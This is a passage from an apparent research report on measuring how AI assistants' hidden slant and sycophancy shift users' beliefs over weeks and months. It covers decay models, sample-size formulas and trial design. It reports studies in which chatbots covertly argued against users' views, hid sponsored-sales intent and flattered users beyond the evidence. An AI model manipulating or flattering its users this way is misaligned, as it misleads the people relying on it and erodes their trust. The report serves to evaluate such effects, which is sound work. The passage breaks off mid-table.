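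Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately afterwards and 6.81 at follow-up. For 26 people, it had also argued for strictness in some cases, and their average rating in those cases rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Both ratings kept moving in the same direction after the first change, as they would if the effect were growing, but neither later movement was statistically significant. For strictness, the p-value was above 0.999, so the data provide no evidence of a further shift.

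The design also makes the effect look more durable than it was. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one next time, with or without a chatbot (regression to the mean). The chatbot almost always argued towards the middle of the scale, so this regression looks like successful persuasion.

Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the control cases by initial rating. Ratings of control cases that started above 5 also fell significantly between the session and the follow-up, while ratings of the cases discussed with the persuasive chatbot barely changed. The researchers took this as proof that the persuasion had lasted. But the control ratings were moving towards the persuaded ones, so the difference between them was decaying.

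A second experiment avoids most of this problem by comparing two randomly assigned groups. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 SD in their inclination towards rule-based judgments and 0.98 SD towards outcome-based ones. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73 SD, or 59% and 74% of their initial size. Lyu, Kim and colleagues call the decay slight, but 59% after two weeks is a weekly retention of 0.77, lower than in the British political experiments. Participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make the change look more lasting than it was.

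### Fast decay, then slow

The longest follow-up so far had different results from the one-month studies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, on British policy questions. In September 2026 they recontacted 2,782 of the people who had been persuaded or had served as controls, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of the original, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

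| Study | Belief | Time to follow-up | Share left | Weekly retention if steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Moral inclinations | 2 weeks | 59–74% | 0.77–0.86 |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, conversation | Policy views | 1 month | 36–42% | 0.79–0.82 |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, short message | Policy views | 1 month | 50% | 0.85 |
| Lin and colleagues | Candidate preference | Over 1 month | 25–34% | 0.73–0.78 or slightly more |
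| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Conspiracy beliefs | 2 months | Nearly all | About 1 |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Policy views | 10 months | 14% | 0.96 |

If 80% of the effect had lasted from each week to the next, less than a hundredth of a point would have been left after ten months. But 1.9 points remained, which suggests that the effect of a push has at least two parts, one that fades within weeks and one that lasts much longer. Perhaps people quickly lose the mood of a conversation but keep a few of the facts.

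Suppose that 60% of each push halves every week and the other 40% loses only 2.5% a week. Then 39% of the push is left after a month and 13% after ten months, close to what the two British studies found. With two speeds of decay, the ceiling is the sum of two separate ceilings:

ceiling = p × (0.6 ÷ 0.5 + 0.4 ÷ 0.025) = 17.2 × p

The total effect of a weekly push of 0.01 SD would then level off at 0.17 SD, compared with 0.05 SD under a steady retention of 0.80. After eight weeks, however, the two versions predict 0.041 and 0.042 SD, so no affordable eight-week trial could distinguish them. Nearly all the extra drift comes from the part that decays slowly, so a follow-up at one month gives little information about where the total will level off.

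These figures are rough because they combine two studies with different models and issues, and because the ten-month estimate has a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points. Refitting the slow part to each end of that interval puts the ceiling between about 9 and 44 weekly pushes. To narrow that range, an evaluator could give a single strong push and survey people after one week, one month, four months and ten months. The four-month survey is particularly useful because, after a push of 0.36 SD, about 2,100 people in each group would be enough to distinguish two-speed decay from a steady 0.80.

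Accounting for decay greatly lowers the estimate for the imaginary user from the start of this report. Her 65 slanted political answers a year would have moved her 0.33 SD if every push had lasted, or about 0.006 SD a week. After a year, the same weekly push produces a shift of 0.03 SD with a steady weekly retention of 0.80, and 0.08 SD with two-speed decay.

### When the weekly push changes

So far the push has been the same every week. But it may shrink as the user approaches the assistant's position or tires of hearing it, and it may grow if her new views lead her to ask different questions. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, starting from a weekly push of 0.01 SD and a retention of 0.98.

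| Assumption | After 8 weeks | After 1 year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push | 0.075 SD | 0.33 SD | 0.50 SD |
| Saturation: the assistant's position is 0.5 SD away | 0.070 SD | 0.22 SD | 0.25 SD |
| Resistance: the push halves after week 12 | 0.075 SD | 0.19 SD | 0.25 SD |
| Feedback: each 0.1 SD of drift adds 0.001 SD to the weekly push | 0.077 SD | 0.41 SD | 1.00 SD |

After eight weeks the four curves are almost identical. Distinguishing the second from the fourth would then take about 270,000 people per group, so an evaluator has to look for each process more directly.

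*Saturation* means that the closer people already are to the position being promoted, the less room they have to move towards it. In the election experiment, half the participants began by saying they were 100% likely to vote. Among Harris supporters who began below 100%, stated likelihood of voting differed by 5.2 points between those who talked to the Harris chatbot and those who talked to the Trump chatbot, compared with 0.5 points among those who began at 100%. Part of this is a limit of the scale, since nobody can report a likelihood above 100%. But Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also found larger shifts among people who initially disagreed with the position, 15.2 points compared with 9.4 for participants in general.

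The saturated curve in the table assumes that each week's nudges close 2% of the remaining distance to the assistant's position. In symbols, if the assistant's position is L away and the nudges close a share a of what remains, then

drift next week = (r − a) × drift this week + a × L

This is the original equation with retention lowered from 0.98 to 0.96. While the nudges continue, an evaluator can't tell from the curve whether users are forgetting or their beliefs have less room to move. Stopping the nudges would distinguish the two, because drift would then decay with a retention of 0.98 rather than 0.96. The evaluator could also measure the push among people who start at different distances from the assistant's position, using several questions so that few people start at the end of a scale.

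Adding factual claims within a single conversation also has diminishing returns. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the persuasive effect rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 added about as much as going from 20 to 40. An unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. If repeated conversations behave the same way, a user who asks twice as many questions will drift less than twice as far. This is a guess, because claims spread over months may not have the same effect as claims made in one conversation.

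*Resistance* would bend the curve downwards later, and could even reverse it if the user starts to move away from whatever the assistant suggests. There is little sign of this so far. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But a label on one message is a weak test of how people react when they notice the same slant repeatedly. An evaluator could test for resistance by measuring how far an identical set of answers shifts beliefs in the first week and again months later, among both regular users and people new to the assistant. If only the regular users move less in the later test, and they began it with similar views to the newcomers, they have probably become resistant. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of more than 30,000 conversational turns, may help. Its participants discussed one topic, such as climate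 change, with the same model for four weeks, and the researchers measured persuasion in each session.

Repetition can also make claims more believable. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) reported that people rated plausible statements as more likely to be true when they were repeated, even without new evidence. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated statements up to 27 times and found that the second encounter raised belief the most, with each later one adding less. If an assistant kept making the same point, this effect would make belief rise faster in the early weeks and more slowly afterwards.

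Repeating a claim might also remind the user of the earlier occasions and so slow the decay of their effects. This would matter more in the long run, because raising retention from 0.80 to 0.90 doubles the ceiling on the total shift. An evaluator can test for this by giving one group 20 slanted answers in one sitting and another group the same answers over ten weeks, then measuring how much of each group's shift remains a month after its last answer. Some of the answers should repeat one claim in different words, and others should make new claims of similar strength, so that the evaluator can separate illusory truth from ordinary persuasion.

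*Feedback* has the largest potential effect. A woman who has become a little less trusting may stop asking how to thank a colleague and start asking what he is hiding, and the new question gives the assistant more opportunities to confirm her suspicion. If g is the extra weekly push for each SD of drift, then

ceiling = p ÷ (1 − r − g)

In the table, g is 0.01, which doubles the ceiling. At 0.02 the ceiling disappears and drift grows by 0.01 SD every week. Above 0.02, drift accelerates until saturation or something else stops it. With a retention of 0.80, g would have to reach 0.20 to remove the ceiling, so strong feedback matters less when people forget quickly. Feedback can also be negative, for example if the suspicious user stops asking about other people.

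An assistant that agrees too readily can create feedback, but so could any other lean. Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week experiment which showed that an assistant's manner can slightly change what people ask it. The experiment didn't show whether a change in belief caused this, so it gives no value for g.

To estimate g, an evaluator can randomly assign people to a leaning or a neutral assistant and collect the opening questions from their conversations each week. The evaluator then sends both groups' questions to the same version of the leaning assistant and counts the signed nudges in its answers. Because the version is the same, any difference in the counts comes from the questions. If the gap in counts widens from week to week along with the gap in the groups' beliefs, the push is growing.

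## Running trials that last for weeks

Evaluators can forecast drift from one-off conversations and follow-up surveys. To check the forecast, they have to give people an assistant for weeks and then measure their beliefs. Few researchers have tried this with political or social beliefs, because such trials are slow and expensive and participants can drop out. The most direct test so far is Kalla's eight-week experiment, which earlier sections cited only for its two main numbers.

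### Eight weeks of covert argument

In a preregistered trial, Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three arms. People in the stealth arm used a custom chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. People in the other two arms used an unmodified chatbot, and those in one of these arms then had one openly persuasive conversation.

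Kalla equates the stealth chatbot's effect of 0.034 SD with 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, and the open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD with 21 points.

The third arm, the open conversation, makes the small effect easier to believe. It changed people's views a lot, so the small effect can't be explained by views on this policy being fixed or by the survey being too insensitive to detect a change.

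The chatbot argued against each person's view, so it pushed supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other. Average support might therefore stay the same even if everybody moved, and the analysis has to measure movement towards the chatbot's side instead. A commercial assistant with a fixed lean would already agree with many of its users, who would have less room to move. In that respect, the trial made persuasion easier than ordinary use would.

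The comparison between the two effects also depends on when the survey takes place. The stealth effect looks tiny compared with the effect of a recent conversation, but much less so compared with that of a conversation two months ago. At the rate of decay in the British political experiments, most of the older conversation's effect would have faded.

### How many people a trial needs

If the three arms were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. The standard error of a difference between two arms of n people is √(2 ÷ n) SD, or 0.044 SD here. If each person's answers before and after correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers lowers the standard error to 0.026 SD. The 95% interval around Kalla's estimate of 0.034 SD would then run from about −0.02 to 0.09 SD. A trial of this size gives good evidence against a large effect, but it can't distinguish an effect of 0.034 SD from zero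 or from 0.08 SD.

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to pass the usual significance test, and another 0.84 so that it passes four times out of five. That gives the formula used throughout this report:

d = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n), so n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d²

Surveying people more than once reduces the number needed. With b surveys before the trial and a surveys after it, all correlated with each other at ρ, the evaluator can multiply n by

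(1 + (a − 1)ρ) ÷ a − bρ² ÷ (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

| Surveys before | Surveys after | Multiplier at ρ = 0.8 | People per arm to detect 0.034 SD | Smallest effect that 1,050 per arm can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 13,600 | 0.12 SD |
| 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 4,900 | 0.07 SD |
| 1 | 3 | 0.23 | 3,100 | 0.06 SD |
| 2 | 3 | 0.16 | 2,100 | 0.05 SD |

Even with five surveys, an arm of 1,050 would be too small. The later surveys should also be grouped at the end of the eight weeks, because spreading them out would measure the average drift over the trial, which is smaller than the final drift. But people remember what they said two days ago, so closely spaced surveys repeat some of the same noise and reduce the required sample size by less than the table suggests.

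In a design like Kalla's, the second and third arms are identical until the open conversation, so researchers could survey participants just before it and use both arms as controls for the stealth arm. This would double the control group without recruiting more participants, cutting the standard error by 13%.

### What to compare the assistant with

The choice of comparison group decides which question a trial answers.

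| The comparison group uses | The difference measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral AI | The effect of the slant | Somebody has to decide what neutral means |
| The unmodified AI | The effect of whatever the researchers changed | Any slant in the unmodified model disappears from the result |
| No AI | The total effect of using AI | People do something else instead |

Kalla's stealth comparison belongs in the second row. If the unmodified chatbot already favored one side of the policy, people in both arms were exposed to that bias, so the 0.034 SD doesn't include its effect.

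In their contest between AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues avoided having to define neutrality by giving the control group a chat with ChatGPT about something non-political. Everyone talked to an AI, but only some discussed the policy. A trial lasting weeks can't easily copy this, because people will bring up politics on their own. The nearest equivalent is probably an assistant that answers questions about the chosen policy with a fixed text that both sides have approved, and answers everything else normally.

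Researchers can measure the total effect of AI by having people stop using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each ChatGPT account for new conversations, including those on other devices. The two-week group became 0.10 SD less lonely than the one-day group and reported meeting more people in person.

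These outcomes are social, so the study doesn't show whether anybody's beliefs changed. But the design would work for beliefs, and it covers every assistant a person uses, which no single developer can do. The one-day control group was a clever choice because its members also signed up to give up AI and did so briefly, which made the two groups' expectations more similar than if the control group had given up nothing.

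The more durable a drift in beliefs is, the less of it a short deactivation reveals. Suppose AI has moved a group of users by 0.20 SD, the drift has levelled off, and half of them now stop using AI for two weeks. The gap between those who stopped and those who carried on would be 0.07 SD with a weekly retention of 0.81, 0.02 SD with the two-speed decay described earlier, and 0.01 SD with a retention of 0.98. Detecting the gap of 0.02 SD would take about 14,000 people per group, even with a baseline survey.

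The opposite design gives AI to people who have never used it. It can detect drift as it builds up, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it only applies to new users and that non-users are becoming harder to find. Users who had held their ChatGPT accounts longer showed a larger drop in loneliness. A trial of beginners might therefore miss effects that take months of regular use to develop, although long-standing users may differ from newer ones in other ways.

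People in a "no AI" group do more of something else instead. In an open question at the end, about 8% of the two-week group's replies mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. If their beliefs changed, part of the change would come from the people they asked. A comparison with no AI is right for a regulator asking how AI affects society, but a developer looking for a slant in its own model would do better with one of the other two comparisons.

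### Four weeks in Italy without a control group

A long trial is hard to interpret without a suitable comparison group, even if its data are rich. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports results from Talk2AI, the four-week dataset mentioned earlier. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with one of four randomly assigned models. Each person discussed the same topic every week, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants rated the strength of their original arguments from 1 to 100 and reported how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

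Convictions stayed fairly stable from week to week, which Carrillo and colleagues interpret as a sign that people remain anchored to their initial opinions. They may well be right. But every participant talked to an AI, so the trial can show whether one model moved people more than another, not whether all four models shifted them in a common direction. Participants also didn't rate their conviction until after the first conversation. If most of the persuasion happened in that conversation and lasted, the four ratings would look just as stable.

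The interface also gave participants some help in resisting. In the first three rounds of each conversation, it offered ready-made replies, including one that told the model it was wrong and another that asked if it was sure. Few people use an assistant with replies like these at home.

The word "only" in the paper's title is a stronger claim than the finding that ratings were stable. It rests on the finding that people who trusted AI more, or were more agreeable, extraverted or fond of thinking hard, reported more change of opinion. People who trust AI may be easier to persuade, or they may just be more willing to credit it with changing their minds. Surveying the opinion itself before and after would help distinguish these explanations.

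### Natural or assigned topics

Talk2AI assigned its topics, so every participant encountered the subject four times. Kalla waited for the topic to arise, as it does in ordinary use, which is more realistic but makes the dose weaker and more variable.

At the average rate of 26 messages a week, a participant would send about 210 messages in eight weeks. If one in 100 touched on the policy, she would see the hidden argument about twice, and a total effect of 0.034 SD would mean 0.017 SD per exposure, over three times the effect this report has assumed for a slightly slanted answer. If one in 20 touched on it, she would see the argument about ten times, and the same total would mean about 0.003 SD per exposure. The small total would be evidence that each nudge is weak in the second case, but in the first it would only reflect how rarely people ask about economic policy. A trial with natural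 topics should therefore report exposures per person alongside the average effect.

Rare exposure also increases the sample a trial needs. Suppose a slant shifts beliefs by 0.10 SD among people who raise the topic, but only 30% ever raise it. The average effect across everyone is 0.03 SD, and the trial needs about 17,400 people per arm. An evaluator who compares only the people who raised the topic needs 1,570 of them per arm, which means recruiting about 5,200 per arm.

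An evaluator can limit the analysis to users who mention the policy, provided the slanted and unmodified chatbots behave identically until a user first mentions it. Selecting participants by what they did during a trial is normally a mistake, because the treatment may have affected what they did, but under this condition the users selected from each arm are comparable. The evaluator has to detect the mention in the user's own message and apply the same filter to both arms. The comparison fails if the slanted chatbot steers conversations towards the policy.

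*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) took a middle way between the two designs. It had 1,983 American partisans choose an issue that mattered to them from a list and write at least 100 characters about their position. A model summarised the position, and participants could correct the summary before the conversation began. This guarantees that participants discuss a subject they care about. The study also balanced its groups by party and by trust in AI, which is worth copying because people who trust AI may respond differently. For a long trial, an evaluator could ask participants to discuss a chosen issue once a week and otherwise use the assistant as they like.

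### Hiding the question that matters

If a survey asks about only one economic policy before and after eight weeks of chatbot use, participants can easily guess what the trial is about. They may then give the answer they think the researchers want, or ask the chatbot about the policy because the survey reminded them of it. The evaluator should mix the three or four questions that matter with about 30 others on subjects such as sleep, shopping and local transport, and run the baseline survey at least several days before participants first use the chatbot.

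An evaluator can use some of the extra questions to check the whole trial, by asking about policies that the slant doesn't touch. If views on bus fares shift as much as views on the target policy, the cause is probably something like uneven dropout rather than the chatbot's arguments. But with 20 such questions, about one will show a "significant" difference by luck.

Participants may notice the slant anyway, so the final survey should ask whether they did. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) treated detection as one of its main outcomes. In a single shopping session, people chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that was trying to sell sponsored titles, and 61% picked a sponsored one. Only 17.9% noticed any bias, and 9.5% did when the chatbot also hid its intent. If each of eight sessions carried an independent 9.5% chance of detection, 55% of people would have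 noticed by the end. The chances surely aren't independent, because some people are more suspicious than others, but low detection in one session doesn't guarantee that it will stay low over two months.

The last question, after those about beliefs, has to be whether participants noticed the nudges. An evaluator shouldn't drop the people who noticed from the main comparison, because the control group has no equivalent people to drop.

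### When people leave

Long trials lose participants, usually at different rates in different groups. Of 2,545 people invited to Talk2AI, 814 finished all four conversations. In the deactivation trial, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, even though the two-week group had the harder task. Money may explain the difference, since people who gave up AI for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, while the others got $5.71.

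If more people leave one group than the other, their departure can create a false effect as large as the one a trial is looking for. Suppose that in both groups, the people who leave trust others 0.5 SD less than those who stay. Losing 14% of one group raises the average trust of those remaining by 0.07 SD, and losing 26% of the other raises it by 0.13 SD. The groups then differ by 0.06 SD, nearly twice Kalla's stealth effect, even if the treatment did nothing.

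A baseline survey lets the evaluator correct for dropout as far as earlier answers predict who will leave. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the dropout they could measure and got similar results. No adjustment helps if people leave because of something the trial did to them. This is a danger in a trial of covert slant, because participants who find the chatbot preachy may quit, leaving those who didn't mind. The evaluator should keep paying people to answer surveys after they stop using the chatbot, and should count them in the arm they started in.

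Partial compliance also dilutes the measured effect. Among people who finished the deactivation trial, 81% of the two-week group had fully complied. If the rest had kept using AI as usual, the measured effect would be 81% of the true one, and detecting it would take about one and a half times as many people. Dropout further increases the number of people to recruit. A trial that needs 4,900 people per arm at the end and expects to lose a fifth should recruit about 6,100 per arm.

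### Consent to a slant nobody mentions

A trial of covert nudging deceives its participants by design. Researchers can skip consent altogether, as they did in the experiment described in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The users didn't know they were part of an experiment, as Gülen (2025) reports in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade*. The setting was realistic, but people who don't know they are in a study can't choose to leave it. Researchers also can't give them a baseline survey of their views without arousing suspicion, so the approach is a poor fit for measuring drift even apart from the ethics.

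Researchers can also ask people to agree to deception in general without telling them its subject. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the model's instructions describe participants who have signed a waiver acknowledging that it may lie to them, and who will learn the correct answers afterwards. For a trial lasting weeks, researchers could state on the consent form that some assistants in the study have altered instructions, that these may affect how they discuss certain subjects, and that everyone will get the details at the end.

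There is some evidence against the usual objection that a warning will spoil the result. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs, which still fell by 9 points out of 100. The researchers estimated a probability of at least 97% that at least half the usual effect remained. However, the AI in that experiment argued openly and with evidence. A quiet slant may depend more on going unnoticed, which an evaluator could test by giving half the participants a more explicit warning.

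Debriefing is supposed to undo the damage to participants' beliefs. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the conspiracy beliefs their model had induced, which is encouraging for trials in which the chatbot makes false claims. It is less clear what to correct when the chatbot used true facts but left some out. The debriefing could list the facts the chatbot omitted, show the participant her conversations with the slanted passages marked, and give the best arguments for the view she started with.

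Nobody could confirm that debriefing had removed a drift of 0.034 SD without a sample as large as the one needed to detect it. Debriefing also ends any measurement of how long the drift lasts. Delaying it for ten months to watch the decay would leave people misled for that whole time, so it seems better to measure retention with open persuasion and debrief the covert arm on the last day. A trial on a policy about to go to a vote should finish well before polling day.

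### From eight weeks to a year

Kalla's 0.034 SD can add up to very different totals, depending on how fast the effects decay. In the first row of the table, every push keeps its full effect. In the second, a constant share of the effect remains each week, close to the average in the one-month political experiments. The third uses the two-speed decay fitted to the one-month and ten-month results.

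| Assumption | Implied weekly push | Drift after 1 year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | 0.0043 SD | 0.22 SD | None |
| Weekly retention of 0.81 | 0.0079 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.04 SD |
| Two-speed decay | 0.0082 SD | 0.11 SD | 0.14 SD |

Applying the carry-over formula backwards to the eight-week result gives the weekly pushes. With a retention of 0.81, about four fifths of the eventual drift had already happened by week eight.

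Sampling error widens the range further. At 0.085 SD, the upper end of the interval calculated above, every figure in the table would be two and a half times as large, and a year without decay would produce a drift of 0.55 SD. At the lower end, there would be no drift.

A second trial with a stronger slant could narrow this down without tens of thousands of people. Suppose participants discuss an assigned issue every week and the effect reaches 0.10 SD after eight weeks. By the end of a year, it would be about 0.12 SD with a retention of 0.81, or 0.31 SD with two-speed decay. About 440 people per arm would be enough to distinguish those outcomes if the eight-week figure were exact. Estimating that figure reliably would take more, about 1,570 per arm, or 570 with a baseline survey. However, participants might notice a slant strong enough to measure with so few people.

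### Do survey experiments exaggerate?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) also note that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under forced exposure. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had earlier stressed that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Simon considers it harder to get people's attention than to persuade them.

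The average effect on a population is the share of people reached multiplied by the effect on each of them. Survey experiments set the share at 100%, but in one real campaign, only 1.7% of targeted voters answered its AI text messages (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, citing CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). If each voter who answered had moved by 0.36 SD, the average shift across all targeted voters would have been 0.006 SD.

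Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and polls then underestimated the Democrats in key races. But advertisements differ from conversations, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. He also points to foreign influence operations that hardly anybody read, which again shows that strangers struggle to get people's attention.

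An assistant that people already use doesn't have this problem. Campaigns have to interrupt voters, whereas over a billion users bring their questions to ChatGPT each week. The argument about attention is a reason to doubt that campaigns will persuade millions of people with chatbots, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the effects of a popular assistant's own slant will add up, which is the subject here.

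Open advocacy seems rare in ordinary use. In an audit described in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, CITP Blog, 2026), a Princeton research centre had 160 Americans put set questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts in the last days before the midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice endorsed a candidate. Milder persuasion may be more common. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) simulated 6,000 everyday conversations with five models to study the persuasive techniques they use when nobody has asked them to persuade. Simulated users can't show whether those techniques change anyone's views. Kalla's stealth arm is the best available evidence that hidden arguments on a single policy don't change people's views much in eight weeks.

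Critics can still argue that an eight-week trial of one topic and one system understates the total influence. Their objection about duration is fair, because the year-end estimates above range from 0.04 to 0.22 SD before allowing for sampling error.

Small shifts on many topics can produce a larger shift in a person's overall political position, measured in SDs. Suppose an assistant leans the same way on 20 policies and moves each view by 0.034 SD. The average of 20 answers moves by the same amount as each answer, but it varies less between people. If views on the policies correlate at 0.2, the SD of the average is 0.49 times that of one answer, so the person's overall position moves by 0.07 SD. This requires each of the 20 policies to come up as often as Kalla's single policy did, which is unlikely for most people.

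Other systems could add to the drift or cancel it, and a trial of one chatbot can't measure that effect. A custom-built chatbot also lacks what a person's usual assistant remembers about her. The Princeton audit avoided this problem by running every question in the participant's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. A long trial could avoid it too by slanting an assistant that people already use, though only the assistant's developer could run such a trial.

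Kalla's argument is more convincing for a single political belief over two months, because a randomised trial under natural use is better evidence than an extrapolation from conversations that people were paid to have. The critics' objections remain unresolved for effects over a year, or for beliefs that friends and newspapers reinforce less. The trial's chatbot also argued against its users' views, while an assistant that people enjoy using is more likely to support them.

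## Measuring drift when the AI agrees with the user

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to affirm a user's views or actions beyond what the evidence warrants. It must be measured separately because it pushes people on opposite sides of a question in opposite directions, and these shifts can cancel out in the average.

### Two camps and a flat average

Suppose a population is split into two equal camps. On some question, one camp averages +1 and the other −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each camp. An assistant agrees with everybody, and after a year the averages are +1.1 and −1.1.

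| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Gap between the camps | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Variance | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| Gap ÷ SD at the time | 1.79 | 1.82 |

The total variance is the variance within each camp (0.5² = 0.25) plus the squared distance of each camp from the centre (1² before, 1.1² after). An evaluator who looked only at the average would report no drift, although both camps have moved.

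A less obvious way to miss the change is to divide each year's gap by that year's SD. The SD grew from 1.12 to 1.21 (last row), so the gap seems to have grown by less than 2% when it grew by 10%. The divisor should be the SD at baseline or in the control group, and it should stay the same throughout.

Real camps are rarely equal. If 70% of people start at +1 and 30% at −1, the same outward movement raises the average by 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.04, which looks like a slight slant towards the majority's view. To separate the two, let u be the shift of the upper camp and l the shift of the lower camp, each compared with similar people in a control group. Then

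slant = (u + l) ÷ 2

outward push = (u − l) ÷ 2

Sycophancy pushes the two camps apart, whereas a slant moves both in the same direction. If the upper camp moves by +0.15 and the lower camp by −0.05, the slant is the average of the two shifts, 0.05, and the outward push from sycophancy is half the difference between them, 0.10.

### Measuring each person from her own starting point

The same idea works for individuals. The evaluator takes the change in each person's answer and reverses its sign for everyone who began below the midpoint. A positive number then always means the person moved further in the direction they already leaned.

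Without that step, results can be hard to interpret. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Compared with users of the default version, people who talked to a version instructed to be objective moved towards disagreeing with the proposals. Naveed and Fain note that this doesn't mean these participants moved away from their starting views.

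Four other measures catch changes that this one misses:

- *Extremity* is the distance from the midpoint, whichever side a person is on. Someone who goes from +10 to −30 has become more extreme, but she has also changed her mind, so the evaluator needs both numbers.
- *Certainty* can still rise among people already at the end of the scale, who have no room to become more extreme.
- *Willingness to reconsider* covers things like apologising after a quarrel, or admitting that one might be wrong, which psychologists call intellectual humility.
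- *Where people go for advice* affects later drift. A woman who stops asking the friend who usually disagrees with her has lost a source of correction, even if none of her beliefs has moved yet.

Regression to the mean, which complicated the Hong Kong experiment on moral judgments, is a particular problem here. Suppose answers to two surveys correlate at 0.8. People who score 1 SD above average in the first survey will score about 0.8 SD above it in the second, even without a chatbot. If a chatbot pushed them 0.1 SD further from the average, a before-and-after comparison would still show them moving about 0.1 SD toward it. Subtracting the change in a randomly assigned control group removes the problem. Sorting people into sides with one survey and taking the baseline from another also helps.

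For each reply in the exposure inventory, coders should record whether it favours what the user already seems to think, as well as whether it favours trust or distrust. One way to check for sycophancy is to ask the same thing both ways. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, observe that a chatbot will probably agree with you whether you suggest that films are getting longer or shorter. Naveed and Fain gave their models 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each side. The default version told both parties that they were not at fault in 25% of cases, and the most sycophantic version did so in 63%.

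### Gun control and private quarrels

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and rated both again. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm the person's view in one group and to question it in another. A third group talked to GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group chatted about owning cats and dogs.

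*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that an affirming chatbot raised the extremity of users' opinions by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. A disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. GPT-4o without instructions didn't raise extremity significantly, which the researchers had not expected. If opinions on such a scale have an SD of about 25 points, the affirming chatbot's effect on extremity is roughly 0.11 SD. That is a lot for one brief conversation, but the researchers measured it immediately afterwards, when such effects are largest.

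The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three newer models, tested which part of sycophancy changes people's attitudes. People who talked to the affirming chatbot ended up more extreme than people who talked to the disagreeable one when the chatbots supplied facts, but not when neither did. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but the one-sided facts changed the attitudes. A developer could therefore remove every compliment from its assistant and still leave most of the effect on attitudes in place.

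Asking users whether an assistant is biased would not reveal the problem either. Participants thought the affirming chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied quarrels instead of politics. They first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post they chose, the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Eleven leading models affirmed the writer in 51% of cases on average. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault and read a reply that either affirmed them or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an affirming or a non-affirming chatbot over eight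 turns.

| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" (1 to 7) | Willingness to repair (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
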